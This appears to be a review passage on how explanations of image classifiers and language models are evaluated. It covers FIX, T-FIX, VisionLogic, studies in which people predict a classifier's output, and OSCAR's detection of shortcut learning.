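In many fields, the useful groups are familiar mainly to experts. A surgeon removing a gallbladder thinks in terms of particular organs and the spaces between them, and a cosmologist thinks in terms of voids and clusters. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) worked with such experts on *The FIX Benchmark*, which measures how well automatically generated groups match the experts' own in six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine.

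Each group g first gets an alignment between 0 and 1. Where annotations exist, this is the group's highest IoU with any annotated region. Elsewhere, the experts supplied a formula. For maps of the universe, for example, a group scores well if it consists purely of void or purely of cluster. The total is

FIXScore = (1/d) × Σᵢ (average alignment of the groups that contain feature i),

where d is the number of features, and a feature in no group counts as 0.

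Suppose an expert divides the zebra picture into the animal, the grass and the fence. A method that returns the four original regions scores 0.75, because the head and body each have an IoU of 0.5 with the animal, while the grass and fence match exactly. A method that returns the whole picture as a single group scores 0.5, although it separates nothing. A method that returns only the grass, matched exactly, scores just 0.25.

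| Groups | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays | Maps of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.465 | 0.215 | 0.548 |
| Random | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| Square patches | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.556 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| SAM | 0.364 | 0.315 | 0.552 |

On the surgery pictures, treating the whole image as one group scores higher than every method that divides it. Its IoU equals the share of the picture that the largest annotated region covers, so the result mostly reflects the size of that region. On the maps of the universe, random groups score about as well as any others, so the score is hardly useful for comparing methods. The void and cluster labels in the Sum-of-Parts study are therefore limited evidence that its groups are meaningful to cosmologists. The chest X-ray results are more informative, though another neural network, not radiologists, drew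 the anatomical outlines.

Jin and colleagues conclude that current methods match expert knowledge poorly. But the score measures only the choice of groups. Quickshift and SAM form groups without using the classifier, so even an explanation whose groups perfectly match those experts use could attribute the prediction to the wrong organ.

### Expert language in written explanations

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to explanations that large language models write in ordinary sentences. A language model splits each explanation into separate claims, discards those that the input does not support or that do not explain the answer, and compares the rest with a list of criteria approved by experts. Each claim scores 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how well it matches the closest relevant criterion. If an explanation contains one claim that matches fully, one that matches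 partly and two that score 0, its score is 1.5/4, or 0.375.

In one example, two models correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One mentions the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which clinicians would not prioritise. The other mentions a temperature of 102°F and a raised heart rate, and scores higher.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models in January 2026 on seven tasks, using 100 examples per task. Average explanation scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 in cosmology and psychology and from 0.22 to 0.77 in medicine. They found no consistent link between a model's accuracy and its explanation score, so a correct answer did not guarantee that the explanation showed expert reasoning.

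A language model drafted the criteria from the literature, and the experts left about 90% unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or the experts may have accepted a plausible list even though they would have written a different one. The score also depends only on the text of the explanation, so a model could get credit for mentioning the temperature and heart rate without having used either to reach its answer. A high IoU likewise doesn't show that the classifier used the selected region.

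### Linking a region to something inside the network

Human judgment can follow a test on the network instead of replacing it. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the numbers that a network passes to its last layer, called activations here. For each class, the last layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. VisionLogic ranks the activations by their contribution to the predicted class and adds them back one at a time until the last layer gives the original prediction.

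Suppose the activation with the largest contribution adds 4 to "zebra" and 5 to "horse", and the next adds 2 to "zebra" and nothing to "horse". "Horse" leads 5 to 4 after the first activation, but "zebra" leads 6 to 5 after the second. If no other class scores higher, VisionLogic stops and selects those two activations. On ImageNet, it typically selected three activations for a vision transformer and one for ResNet-50.

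VisionLogic then looks for the part of the picture responsible for each selected activation. It sets a threshold for the class, usually the lowest value the activation had in the training pictures of that class for which VisionLogic selected it. (For negative activations, it uses the highest value.) It then uses Grad-CAM to find a candidate region, blurs that region, and runs the network again. The region passes if blurring it moves the activation past the threshold, for example from 1.1 to 0.7 when the threshold is 0.8. If the region fails, VisionLogic adds areas with weaker Grad-CAM values, and if that fails too, it repeats the search with Score-CAM.

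A region that passes is necessary, in this blurred sense, for an activation, but not always for the prediction, since Geng and colleagues do not require the predicted class to change. The test is also not very hard to pass. In a sample of 100 pictures, the search succeeded for 116 of 129 activations in ResNet-50, but randomly placed rectangles of similar area succeeded for 105. The accepted regions from the guided search were smaller, with a median of 46% of the picture against 61% for the random ones, but a region that covers nearly half the picture is still not very specific.

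People then name the activations by looking at the regions from many pictures. One activation in ResNet-50 responded to both fox ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular, so the name "fox ears" would be wrong for churches. One activation in a ConvNeXt network was selected in at least 1% of the training pictures in 534 of the 1,000 classes, so a single short name is unlikely to cover all its uses.

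### Liking an explanation and predicting the classifier

In the ShapBPT study, students ranked the maps they found most helpful, which shows their preferences. Researchers can test whether an explanation actually helps by asking people to predict the classifier's output. Colin and colleagues designed such a test in 2022, and Geng and colleagues used it for VisionLogic. Participants first see pictures with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predict its output for new pictures without explanations.

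Of 531 people recruited online, 465 passed the screening. Some saw no explanations, some saw simple saliency maps, and the rest saw regions from VisionLogic, ACE or CRAFT. Like VisionLogic, ACE and CRAFT look for visual patterns that recur across pictures. Each person's result is their average accuracy over three sessions, and the table shows the average result for each condition divided by the average for people who saw no explanations.

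| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Saliency map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

For huskies and wolves, where the classifier had a bias for people to discover, VisionLogic raised accuracy from about 68% to 85%, significantly higher than every other condition. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report significant gains over ACE and CRAFT. For the foxes, which tested whether people could understand the classifier's mistakes, no method did better than giving no explanation.

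The 465 people were split among 15 conditions, so the groups were small, and the smallest had 18 people. Still, the design detects explanations that look convincing but don't help. Most of the scores for saliency maps, ACE and CRAFT were at or below 1, so people who saw those explanations usually learned no more about the classifier than people who saw only its predictions.

People can also predict the classifier's output well without understanding it correctly. Without any explanation, participants already predicted its output for otters and beavers about 89% of the time, possibly by recognising the animals and assuming the classifier was right. An explanation could even improve predictions by pointing to the wrong cue. If every snowy picture contains bare trees, a person who believes the classifier uses the trees will predict its output as well as someone who knows it uses the snow. To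 tell these two people apart, the test would need pictures with snow but no trees and pictures with trees but no snow.

### Searching many pictures for a shortcut

In the experiments with the snow behind the wolves and the codes on scanned documents, researchers already knew which cue to look for. Finding an unsuspected cue is harder, especially if people cannot see it. For example, neural networks can often predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot. Someone looking at a map of such a scan might see a highlighted region without realizing that it reveals the patient's sex.

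*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) responds with OSCAR, which pools the attribution maps of many pictures. It compares three networks: the one under examination, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. OSCAR divides every picture into the same regions, using a grid, superpixels or an anatomical atlas. It ranks the regions in each picture by their average attribution, then takes each region's median rank over the whole test set.

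It then measures whether the examined network and the sex predictor rank the regions alike, beyond what the balanced network would lead one to expect. To do this, it predicts both rankings from the balanced network's ranking with a straight line and correlates what is left over. Suppose four regions of a face have these ranks, where 1 is the most important:

| Network | Hair | Forehead | Cheeks | Jaw |
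|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced hair-colour network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sex predictor | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Examined hair-colour network | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The partial correlation is 0.87. The examined network should be looking at hair but ranks the jaw first, as the sex predictor does.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on networks trained to recognise blond hair in portraits, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They created the shortcuts on purpose. In one training set of 10,000 portraits, 4,975 showed blond women, 4,975 showed men who were not blond, and only 50 were exceptions. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the portraits, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays, and 0.89 for the brain scans. Using grids or superpixels made almost no difference, perhaps because the underlying Grad-CAM maps are so smooth.

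As Achara and colleagues added exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the portraits. This is the best evidence that OSCAR responds to the shortcut. A more common test measures how well a person's sex can be predicted from the network's internal values. It gave nearly the same result for the biased and balanced portrait networks (0.982 and 0.972, where 0.5 is guessing), so a network can contain information about sex without depending on it much.

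They also used the identified regions to correct the biased networks at test time, reducing the influence of regions associated with sex and increasing that of regions associated with the task. For a ResNet50 trained on the portraits, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and sex rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Applying the same adjustments in the wrong places left it at about 21%. For InceptionV3, worst-group accuracy rose from 17.2% to 38.0%. On chest X-rays, the correction helped one network a little and made the other slightly worse, possibly because fluid does not always appear in the same place.

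OSCAR requires labels for the suspected attribute. It could not discover a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray if the user had asked only about sex and the mark was unrelated to sex. It also needs pictures that line up, so that the same region shows roughly the same body part each time. A document code that moves around the page would be spread over many regions. Two networks can also use the same region for different reasons. For example, one might use hair colour and the other hair length.

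Achara and colleagues mention an earlier approach that doesn't require anyone to name a suspected cue first. Lapuschkin and colleagues cluster attribution maps to find strategies that a classifier uses repeatedly. According to Carter and colleagues, Lapuschkin's team found classifiers that relied on source tags and artificial padding, which people can recognise. If people can't recognise a cue, someone would still have to guess what it is and train a second network to test the guess.
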